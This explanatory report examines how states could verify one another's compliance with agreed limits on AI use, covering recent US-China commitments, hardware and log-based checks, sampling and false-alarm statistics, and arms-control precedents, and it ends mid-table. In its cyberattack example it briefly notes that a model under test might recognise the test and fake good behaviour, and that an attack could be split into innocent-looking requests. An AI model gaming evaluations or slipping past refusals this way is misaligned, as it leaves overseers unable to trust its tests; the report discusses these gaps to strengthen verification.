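# Verifying that other states' AI systems follow agreed restrictions, and responding to violations

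## What states have agreed about AI use, and what verification means

In arms control, and more recently in AI governance, verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. States have begun to make commitments about their own use of AI. More than fifty governments have endorsed an American declaration on military AI, and the United States and China have made joint statements about human control of nuclear weapons and, by the American account, of major military operations. These are political commitments, not treaties, and none gives one state a way to check another. Much of the technical work on checking AI agreements has dealt with the training of new models, but the commitments states have made concern use, which is harder to observe.

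### The parts of a deployed AI system

A modern AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a satellite image, into an output. Developers train the model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs for a very large set of examples come out right. The weights and a fairly short program make up the whole model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A government can use such an open-weight model without any other government learning of it.

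Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Training and inference both use AI chips, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. Training a leading model uses many linked chips for weeks or months. Inference can run on far fewer, and the same chips can do either job.

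Most users reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send requests to the operator's data centre and receive the output without holding the model's weights. The user, the operator and the chips may be in three different countries. Governments already struggle with this in trade policy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions new US limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

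All this makes a deployed system hard to observe from abroad. An analyst with satellite images can estimate a data centre's size and electricity use, but cannot tell which model is running there or whether it is sorting tax records or selecting targets. The operator can swap one model for another by loading a different file. A foreigner who queries the public API sees only the public service's outputs, while the country's armed forces may run something else on a closed network. Even full access would leave gaps, because developers themselves find many properties of their models hard to verify. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, cautions that this is so because the methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough.

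Hardware is easier to check. The board points out that advanced AI needs a lot of it, that large installations are detectable, that chips can be counted, and that suppliers can withhold them, unlike an algorithm that has already spread. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. These facts help more with checking large training runs than with checking restrictions on use, because a forbidden use may need only a small share of the chips in a building otherwise doing permitted work, and, as the board also warns, an operator can rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

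### Commitments of 2023 and 2024

The broadest text so far is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US government introduced it in February 2023 and released a revised version that November with a first group of endorsing states. By late 2024 more than fifty states had joined, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree to review the legality of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications such as weapons, define what each system is for and test it for that purpose, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

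The Declaration is not legally binding. It does mention audits, but the auditors are to be the state's own defence personnel, and endorsing states gain no right to see one another's records. The February version had also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The revised text dropped that point. (Autonomous weapons are the subject of separate UN talks.)

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the United States and China agreed there for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months beforehand. In mid-2026, Asia Society's policy analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between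 the two countries.

The Lima understanding is an affirmation by two leaders. It creates no legal obligation, and neither government offered to show the other any evidence of compliance. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not software that filters early-warning data or ranks options for a president, even if that software influences the president's decision.

Officials from the two countries had already held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials ran the dialogue, and no institution with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them had a stake in continuing it.

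### The US-China summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Asia Society observed that after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese government formally announced a new AI dialogue but the US government issued no statement of its own.

The Washington summit produced written accounts of the dialogue from both governments. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's Axios article, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), its AI provisions are a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. In a one-page statement, China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel,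 the November talks and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), describes the statement as light on details.

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not just for a more powerful future kind. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it. But Zhao (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, reported for the state broadcaster that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson said only that the ministry respected the American wording.

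Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either state may do with AI. According to the Chinese account of the White House talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi called for joint efforts against misuse and for continued human control of the technology, but named no use that either side would give up. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel might one day help with verification, since an alert would be a government's own report that something had gone wrong, but no public commitment requires a government to send one. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds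 Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

No session of the formal US-China dialogue on AI has been confirmed, although the two countries discussed AI in trade talks before their leaders created the formal dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that trade delegations led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Qin's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that four days later a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called this a first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. That would explain why the White House wrote of a "next" meeting. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the formal dialogue's first session, the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to the department in charge,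 according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes still listed the talks as due on 17 November.

The strongest claims of agreement come from the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, which is also the least documented. No White House readout of the meeting appears to be public, so the American version rests on two interviews. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's report of that interview contains two versions of the rule. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other says no "major military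 operation" may begin without a human. The first would cover a drone's choice of target and perhaps a supply officer's routing software, while a single human order at the start of a campaign might satisfy the second.

The official Chinese account contains neither version. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate, guard against AI safety risks, and make sure AI always stays under human control. The account does not mention military AI or guardrails, and the action plan it mentions is for the US-China relationship as a whole. The two accounts are compatible, since a general principle of human control would cover military operations too. But if the United States accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, a Chinese official could cite the published record and reply that China had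 never accepted a rule about military operations. The understanding is not legally binding, and neither government has announced any means of checking it. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how it would work.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

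The proposal is not yet binding, but it refers to independent checks, and the US-China statements contain nothing comparable. The significance of that reference depends largely on how negotiators define such checks. Outside experts who test a company's model before release provide an independent check on the company, but they provide one on a state only if other states can rely on their findings and the tests cover the systems the state itself uses.

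### Verification, monitoring, evaluation and enforcement

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes verification broadly, as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, and applies it to claims about developers as well as governments. Between states, the term has a narrower sense, in which a verifying state tries to find out whether an inspected state is complying with an agreed restriction. An agreed restriction is a limit on the use of AI that two or more states have accepted, whether or not it is legally binding. In a mutual agreement, each state both verifies and is inspected.

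Writers on AI policy often use "verification" loosely to mean monitoring, evaluation or enforcement. Suppose the United States and China wrote down the stricter reading of Shenzhen, so that a human had to approve every military decision in which AI played a part. Monitoring would mean collecting satellite images of command centres, intercepted messages or logs of approvals. Evaluation would mean putting a decision-support model through simulated crises to see whether it waits for approval. Verification would mean using the results of both to judge whether the other side was keeping the rule. Enforcement would be whatever a state then did to impose consequences for a violation.

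Each of these can happen without the others. Intelligence agencies monitor foreign militaries where no agreement exists. Evaluation is already routine within countries. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, according to Asia Society. But a thorough test of a model in Washington gives Beijing no evidence about which AI systems the US armed forces are running. In a speech reported by The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to bring an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. This exchange would be cooperation on evaluation. It would not itself check anything, but it could give the two sides a shared vocabulary for later checks.

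The chip limits that Washington tightened three days before Shenzhen are a unilateral trade measure. They do not enforce an AI agreement, and no Chinese violation of one triggered them. In future, the line between verification and enforcement could blur, because the Scientific Advisory Board expects that some verification technologies could also prevent violations, for instance through chips that will not run a forbidden computation. In most designs, though, verification ends with a finding. The board lists three uses for such a finding, or the prospect of one: detecting non-compliance, deterring deliberate violations, and letting a complying state prove its compliance.

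### Checking from outside and checking with cooperation

A verifying state can gather evidence without the other state's consent, and the other state cannot easily block it. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for a state's own remote monitoring methods, mainly satellites and signals intelligence. For AI, the verifying state can also use chip export and shipping records, queries to a public API, and testimony from former insiders. These methods mostly reveal buildings, chips and electricity use, so they provide limited evidence about whether a state is following restrictions on how it uses AI.

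Evidence about the model and its purpose usually requires the inspected state's help. The Scientific Advisory Board names four ways to obtain such evidence: audits by people with access to a site or its records, software that keeps an audit trail that is difficult to falsify, hardware that attests to what an operator has done, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The first three require the state to grant access or install the technology. Whistleblowing depends only partly on the state's cooperation, because an employee may speak without permission but is much more likely to do so where the law offers protection. The conditions that exporting states attach to chips also depend partly on cooperation, since the buyer must accept them to buy the chips.

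The board describes a trade-off between transparency and security for the inspected state, because even the location and number of its chips can reveal something of strategic value. Some of the board's proposals try to limit this exposure. Tamper-detecting meters, for example, could report how much power chips use and how they communicate, but not what they compute, which protects secrets but can also hide violations. Another proposal is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The experts disagree widely about hardware that could verify more and that rival states could trust. Their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, so the board suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

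Verification also needs an institution to carry it out, and Asia Society argues that neither the US nor China has a suitable one. In the US, CAISI has the expertise to test models but no power over their release, while the security agencies have the authority but were not designed to test models. In China, several ministries claim responsibility for AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate advanced systems. Until that changes, a leader who wanted to offer inspections would have trouble naming an agency to host the other side's inspectors or to conduct inspections in return.

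## Turning a restriction into claims that can be checked

An agency receiving foreign inspectors would first need to know what they had come to establish, and the promises states have made so far would not help much. The principle that humans must always keep control of AI, for example, does not specify which systems or decisions it covers or what counts as control, so a government accused of breaking it could offer almost any record in its defence. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise says that agreements on nuclear weapons must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

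Diplomats often prefer loose wording because two governments can accept it without settling their disagreements, but it causes trouble when one accuses the other of breaking the agreement. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". As ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* points out, neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Investigators may be able to trace stolen files to a foreign server, but they cannot learn from the files why a government wanted them.

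Verification needs a checkable claim, meaning a statement about a system or its use that specified evidence could confirm or refute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, has to determine whether civilian nuclear programmes really are civilian, which is a question of purpose. In practice, its inspectors look for the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which they can weigh. For plutonium, that quantity is eight kilograms. AI has no equivalent unit, because the amount of computing a task takes is a poor indicator of whether the task is forbidden.

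In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns writers on AI against treating the IAEA's work and arms control as interchangeable. The IAEA's work concerns civilian activity inside a state, while in arms control states check one another under a protocol they have negotiated. Limits on a government's own use of AI belong with arms control. The protocol can require extensive access, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did, or rely entirely on remote sensors, as the nuclear test ban does. Either way, the parties have to agree beforehand which observations would count as inconsistent with the rule.

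### What a restriction can limit

A restriction on AI use can specify which model may run, what tests it must pass first, who may use it, for what tasks, where, and with what human approval. Checking each of these terms requires different evidence.

| What the restriction limits | Example of a checkable claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Only models on an agreed list run in these data centres | A short code computed from each approved set of weights, and logged outputs that inspectors can reproduce by running those weights |
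| Prior tests | Every listed model passed an agreed test before deployment | Test results, with proof that the tested weights and the running weights are the same |
| Users | Only licensed organisations can send requests to the model | Account and access records, and an inventory of every copy of the weights |
| Tasks | No request in the declared traffic belongs to a forbidden category | Complete logs of inputs, outputs and tool use, which inspectors or an agreed program can search |
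| Place | The model runs only in named buildings | Records from the chips in those buildings, and a search for copies and chips elsewhere |
| Human approval | A named officer approved each operation of a given type before it began | Time-stamped approvals that match the system's own logs |

Rules on models and tests are the easiest to check because they concern a file. If someone alters a single weight, the file's hash changes, and inspectors can see that without understanding what the model does. Rules on who may use a model and where hold only while nobody has copied the weights, so they cannot hold for an open-weight model.

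Rules on tasks are even harder to check, because the same output can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. A model that finds lorries in satellite images might be helping a relief agency plan deliveries or an air force pick targets, and the logs could look identical. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. These records would help when the model acts for itself, since connecting to a weapons system leaves a different trace from scheduling a delivery, but not when the model only gives an answer that a person acts on later. Human approval is similarly hard to verify, because a signature proves that an officer approved but is poor evidence that the officer had the time or information to refuse.

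The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related debate in domestic regulation over whether to regulate AI models or their uses, and finds that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. Between states, rules on uses are also more intrusive, because foreign inspectors need to know what people asked the AI for as well as which model file was running.

Negotiators would probably combine several kinds of limit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines rules that would require every AI system, even one used only internally, to be on an approved list before deployment. A system might qualify for the list by passing a standard set of evaluations. A second list would forbid certain uses, including covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with high-risk work in fields such as biology and chemistry.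 The paper also predicts that which rules negotiators consider will depend largely on how well compliance can be verified.

### Four claims that cover every large use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) restates each rule as a measurable property of the models, data and code an operator uses, where "data" includes the requests and outputs of a deployed system. For example, an order to stop deploying a dangerous model becomes a claim that no new outputs from that model exist, and a duty to screen requests becomes a claim about which inputs reached the model. To check most such rules, however different they look, inspectors have to find out which models, data and code the operator really used and then run the relevant test on them.

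The process begins with a confidential declaration by the inspected side. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Suppose a company declares that one of its data centres spent March answering customers' questions with a certain model. The verifying state would then have four things to establish:

- The declared use is what the company says it is. The logged answers came from that model, working on the logged questions.
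- The declared model and data have the required properties. The model passed the agreed test, say, or the logs contain no forbidden requests.
- The declared work accounts for the data centre's computing time, which leaves no room for a large unreported job.
- No hidden data centre exists, and no scattered collection of chips that could do the work of one.

Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from the IAEA, which checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. They separated accuracy from compliance because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. A company might report a deployment that lacked a required approval and hope nobody notices.

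If all four claims are true, every large use of AI chips complied with the rule. But a violator can choose the kind of violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible violator would build one, and the real chance of detection would be about 20 percent. A violator could also spread small violations across several gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety margin in the thresholds.

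Narrower claims take less work to verify. For example, a state can show that a particular answer came from a particular model without proving anything about hidden data centres. But most restrictions on use require showing that something never happened, which usually takes all four checks.

Baker and colleagues also limit their scheme to activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, since checking smaller uses would mean intruding on ordinary computers. For example, a rule about 90 percent of a leading model's training data falls within their scope, but a rule about all of it might not, because someone could break it with very little computing. A rule that AI must never be used for a given purpose has the same problem. They concede that a leading model may be dangerous even when run at small scale, but think that devices on network cables and security features in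 chips might eventually cover small deployments too.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, also examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches to verifying such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the approaches differ in whether the verifying state mainly has to trust people, mathematics or equipment.

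Oversight relies on auditors, inspectors and staff who are willing to talk. People can ask what a system is for, which no instrument can measure. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but of uncertain value, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Inspectors also need special tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without them, someone standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations.

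Proof relies on cryptography. Lawfare explains that one party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other party only the result, in a form that proves the right code ran on the right data. Purely cryptographic proof was still far too slow for large models in early 2025. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving one token of output, roughly a word fragment, from a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on a chip that could normally produce 668 tokens per second, a slowdown of about 500,000 times. A proof also covers only the data submitted for it, so it cannot show that nothing else was running.

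Infrastructure, meaning security features in chips, power meters and devices on network cables, can help with that gap because it can record everything that happens at a site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that focused work could produce and install external devices in perhaps several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. But the devices reveal nothing about sites that lack them, and the inspected state must be satisfied that they are not also being used to spy on it.

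The approaches depend on one another. Network devices could supply the starting records for a proof, and inspectors would have to make sure that no cable bypassed the devices. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

### Which agreements states could verify

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues sorted possible AI agreements into five families. They judged whether states could already verify an example from each family, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

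| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
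| Regulate | Regulate data-centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that scored "yes" in 2025 involve giving or pooling something, and they resemble older deals over nuclear energy and other sensitive technology. They are politically possible only if the sending state will tolerate some risk of misuse. Restrictions on use belong to the "regulate" family, which is held back because states cannot credibly show which computations they have run. One way to reach the "yes" for data centres would be for states to install special-purpose verification hardware in them and test secret data in a jointly guarded neutral data centre. AI-enabled weapons remain difficult even after five years, for political and technical reasons.

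These are experts' judgements about designs, not results from a working system. Harack and colleagues tried to make them robust with four pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking too. The second is that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to regulate even those uses in detail, so verification has to be compatible with secrecy.

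The assumption about algorithms matters a great deal for deployed systems, because a forbidden use that occupies a thousand chips today might later need only ten, and would then fall below a threshold like the one Baker and colleagues use. The "yes" for data centres is therefore most convincing for sites that the parties have agreed to equip and inspect. Verification also depends on political will. Harack and colleagues say that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without it, and Panda likewise thinks politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification.

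### A worked example: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Suppose two states agree on "no AI-run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". Parts of this rule can be checked, even though Harack and colleagues regard cyberweapons as a particularly hard subject for agreements, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret and attackers can disguise where an attack came from.

Negotiators would have to define the terms first. They could attach a list of protected facilities, such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals. They would have to decide whether "attack" includes breaking into a control system and waiting there, or only causing damage. An attack might count as "AI-run" if a model chose and carried out the steps without a human approving each one. The two states would also need to settle whether each is responsible for what companies and criminals on its territory do. Negotiators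 could then turn the rule into several different claims.

An outcome-based version of the claim is that no AI-run attack from the inspected state has damaged a listed facility. The evidence would be the victim's own records, so the verifying state would not need anyone's permission to collect it. Checking this claim would detect a destructive attack after it happened but miss an intruder lying dormant in the network. Even after a blackout, the victim might be unable to establish who was responsible, or whether a model or a person had chosen the commands.

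Another version of the claim is that every model companies in the inspected state offer to the public refuses, in an agreed test, to attack a simulated power station. Foreign testers could check this through the public API and would catch a company that had left out the necessary safeguards. But they couldn't check private deployments, and Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator might recognise the test and fake good behaviour. A patient user could also divide an attack into requests that each look innocent. Extending the claim to the armed forces' models would cover some of the private deployments, but it might also deprive a state of models it could use to look for weaknesses in its own power grid, which takes much the same skill as attacking one.

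The states could instead make a claim about use, namely that no model in a declared data centre has sent commands to a listed facility without the owner's permission. A program in a neutral data centre could check this by searching tamper-evident logs of tool use and network traffic, and report only a pass or a fail. The check would catch failed attempts and attacks still in progress, but it would miss an attack that reached the power station through a chain of hijacked computers, because the station's address would not appear in the log. It would also miss a model that wrote the attack software for a person to launch from a laptop, although under the definition above that would not be an AI-run attack. False alarms are also likely, because an authorised security test looks like an attack until someone produces the authorisation.

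Finally, the inspected state could claim that it has declared all its large AI clusters and that the declared work accounts for their computing time. The evidence would include chip counts and power measurements. This claim is not itself about cyberattacks, but without it a violator could use a data centre that keeps no logs. Checking it would help to expose a hidden operation large enough to attack thousands of targets at once, but would miss a small team running an open-weight model on a single server. A server with eight large AI chips can hold a model with a trillion weights in memory, and it would be far below any threshold set in thousands of chips.

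Together, these claims would make it risky for a state to order a large campaign from major data centres, but they would do little against a state that wanted to carry out a single attack from one server.

### Whether a checkable claim still serves the rule

These claims all differ from the rule that the two states agreed on. A government could satisfy them all and still cause a blackout, or fail one because a technician lost some logs. The same thing has happened in arms control. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers, which satellites could count. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads rose while launchers stayed within the limits.

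Inspectors may be able to establish that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, or that the model scored below a given level on a risk test. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. They say rules should target harmful activity as narrowly as possible, and that where this can't be done, states may need cautious thresholds, which they should reassess as understanding improves. They want technical experts, policymakers and the people affected to take part in that work. They also observe that the equipment for running tests need not depend on the rule. If inspectors can already establish which models, data and code an operator used, the parties can replace a poor test without rebuilding the whole system.

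Revising the tests works well for rules about models, because a better test can detect a dangerous model that passed an earlier one. It works less well for rules about use, because no new test will cover a server too small to be declared or show what someone did with an answer after it left the data centre. Changing a test also requires both states to agree, and a state that benefits from a loophole has a reason to refuse. Negotiators could limit the damage from loopholes by stating the rule's purpose in the agreement alongside the claims, so that a state could object to conduct that met every claim but still defeated the purpose.

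## How much certainty is enough

Once two states have agreed which claims to check, they must still decide how much doubt to accept, because no inspection can rule out every violation. Arms controllers use a standard called adequate, or effective, verification, which requires that the verifying state be able to detect a significant violation early enough to respond.

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, used this standard in a December 1987 speech defending the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The speech is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But he argued that hidden missiles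 would have little military value, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing.

The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, defines verification as adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. This can require much less certainty than Nitze's version. A state has to detect nearly all serious violations if it wants to respond to every one, but it can deter them with a lower chance of detection, as long as the risk of being caught outweighs the expected gain.

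Which violations matter depends on the rule. A few forbidden messages would do little to undermine a ban on AI-run influence campaigns, because a campaign needs volume. But a rule that humans must decide on any nuclear launch fails if it is broken once, and detecting the violation the next day would be useless. Nitze's argument about hidden missiles works less well for AI, because a hidden copy of a model needs no troops or bases, and its owner can test it indoors.

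### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions from abroad but could not always tell them from earthquakes, as Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The negotiators therefore discussed letting foreign inspectors visit the sites of a fixed number of unexplained events each year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

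The United States had been reducing the number of inspections it asked for. In an earlier letter, held by the American Presidency Project, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States had come down from between twelve and twenty inspections to between eight and ten. By 15 April 1963, when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev, the number was seven. In that letter, included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they called the remaining difference "real and substantial" but not impossible to resolve. They also mentioned a suggestion from neutral countries for a quota covering several years, which the parties could use more flexibly than an annual one.

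Americans disagreed about whether they needed seven inspections. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the government argued that a country could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but advances in seismology had made its insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed over the number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley concludes that both three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. In the preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985), Frank Blackaby, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, remarks that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

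The two sides disagreed about the order of negotiation as well as the number. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and settle the other matters afterwards, while Kennedy and Macmillan thought they could not agree on a number until they knew how the inspections would work. They had a point, since three visits by inspectors with wide access might reveal more than seven with very little. That July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, this removed the need for on-site inspections. States that cannot agree on inspections for AI could likewise restrict only the uses that others can observe from outside, but that would leave most of the uses discussed so far unrestricted.

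### Checking a sample of uses

For a deployed AI system, the closest equivalent to the inspection quota is the number of logged uses that inspectors may check. Suppose that a fraction f of the logged uses violate the rule, and inspectors check n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a permitted use. The chance that all n checks do so is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one violation is:

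1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one use in a thousand violates the rule, 3,000 checks give about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. If only one in a million does, inspectors need about 3 million checks for the same chance. In general, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of uses that violate the rule. The size of the log hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million.

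A violator can make detection harder by keeping the share of forbidden requests small. On a service that handles a billion requests a day, one in a million is still a thousand forbidden requests. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on random sampling may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise, which is one reason they limit their scheme to large-scale uses. The time each check takes also matters. Computers could re-run 3 million requests to see which model had answered them, but a person who spent one minute judging the purpose of each would need 50,000 hours.

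These figures assume that the checker recognises every violation it sees. If it recognises only a share s of them, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ. With one violation per thousand uses and a checker that misses half, 3,000 checks give a 78 percent chance instead of 95, and inspectors need about 6,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. But extra checks help only if the misses are random. If the checker always misses requests written in a certain code, a violator can use that code every time. No number of checks can find uses that the operator never logged. An inspected state with something to hide can manipulate the data, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats as the central difference between inspection and ordinary statistics.

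A checker can also flag permitted uses by mistake. Suppose it examines 3 million records, three of them violations, and wrongly flags one permitted use in a thousand. It will produce about 3,000 false flags along with the three real ones. A fully compliant state's log would produce nearly the same number, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from the count alone. They would have to examine the flagged records more carefully, which may mean seeing more of what the other state's users are doing.

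### How far to believe an alarm

False alarms cause the same trouble when a government has to judge another state's overall conduct. Suppose the verifying state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other state is violating the agreement in any given year. Also suppose the verifying state's monitoring system raises an alarm in 90 percent of years with a violation and 10 percent of years without one.

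Suppose a state commits a violation in 5 percent of years, and a monitoring system detects 90 percent of violations but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of compliant years. Over a thousand years, it would raise an alarm in 45 of the 50 years with a violation and in 95 of the 950 years without one. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, would be true. An official could truthfully tell ministers that the system detects 90 percent of violations, yet an accusation based on one of its alarms would probably be false. The absence of an alarm is a more reliable sign, because it reduces the chance of a violation from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

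The result depends heavily on how suspicious the government already was. If it had put the chance of a violation at 30 percent before the alarm, the same alarm would be about 79 percent likely to be true. Two officials can therefore agree on everything about the monitoring system and still disagree about how likely an alarm is to be true.

A second alarm helps a great deal if it comes from a system whose mistakes are unrelated to the first system's. If the two systems had the same error rates, then in the thousand years both would raise an alarm in about 40 years with a violation and in fewer than 10 without one, so a double alarm would be about 81 percent likely to be true. But if both systems relied on the same faulty power meter, the figure would stay at 32 percent. If the second system repeated half of the first system's false alarms, the figure would be about 46 percent.

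Waiting for two alarms also means missing more violations, because both independent systems would catch the same violation only 81 percent of the time. If the verifying state acted on either alarm, it would catch 99 percent of violations but would suspect an innocent state in 19 percent of the years it complied. A government could therefore treat one alarm as grounds for asking questions and two as grounds for an accusation.

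### The six layers

Harack and colleagues conclude that all verification tools are imperfect and that states will often need to combine them. Baker and colleagues propose combining six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four claims in their scheme, from the accuracy of declarations to the absence of hidden data centres. They describe the layers as "largely independent" and say a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

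| Layer | What it depends on | Could it cover a small deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Trustworthy chip suppliers and designs | Perhaps |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted, and a secure computer cluster to analyse the data | Perhaps |
| Sensors that measure power use and the like | Secure sensors, and a secure computer cluster to analyse the data | Unlikely |
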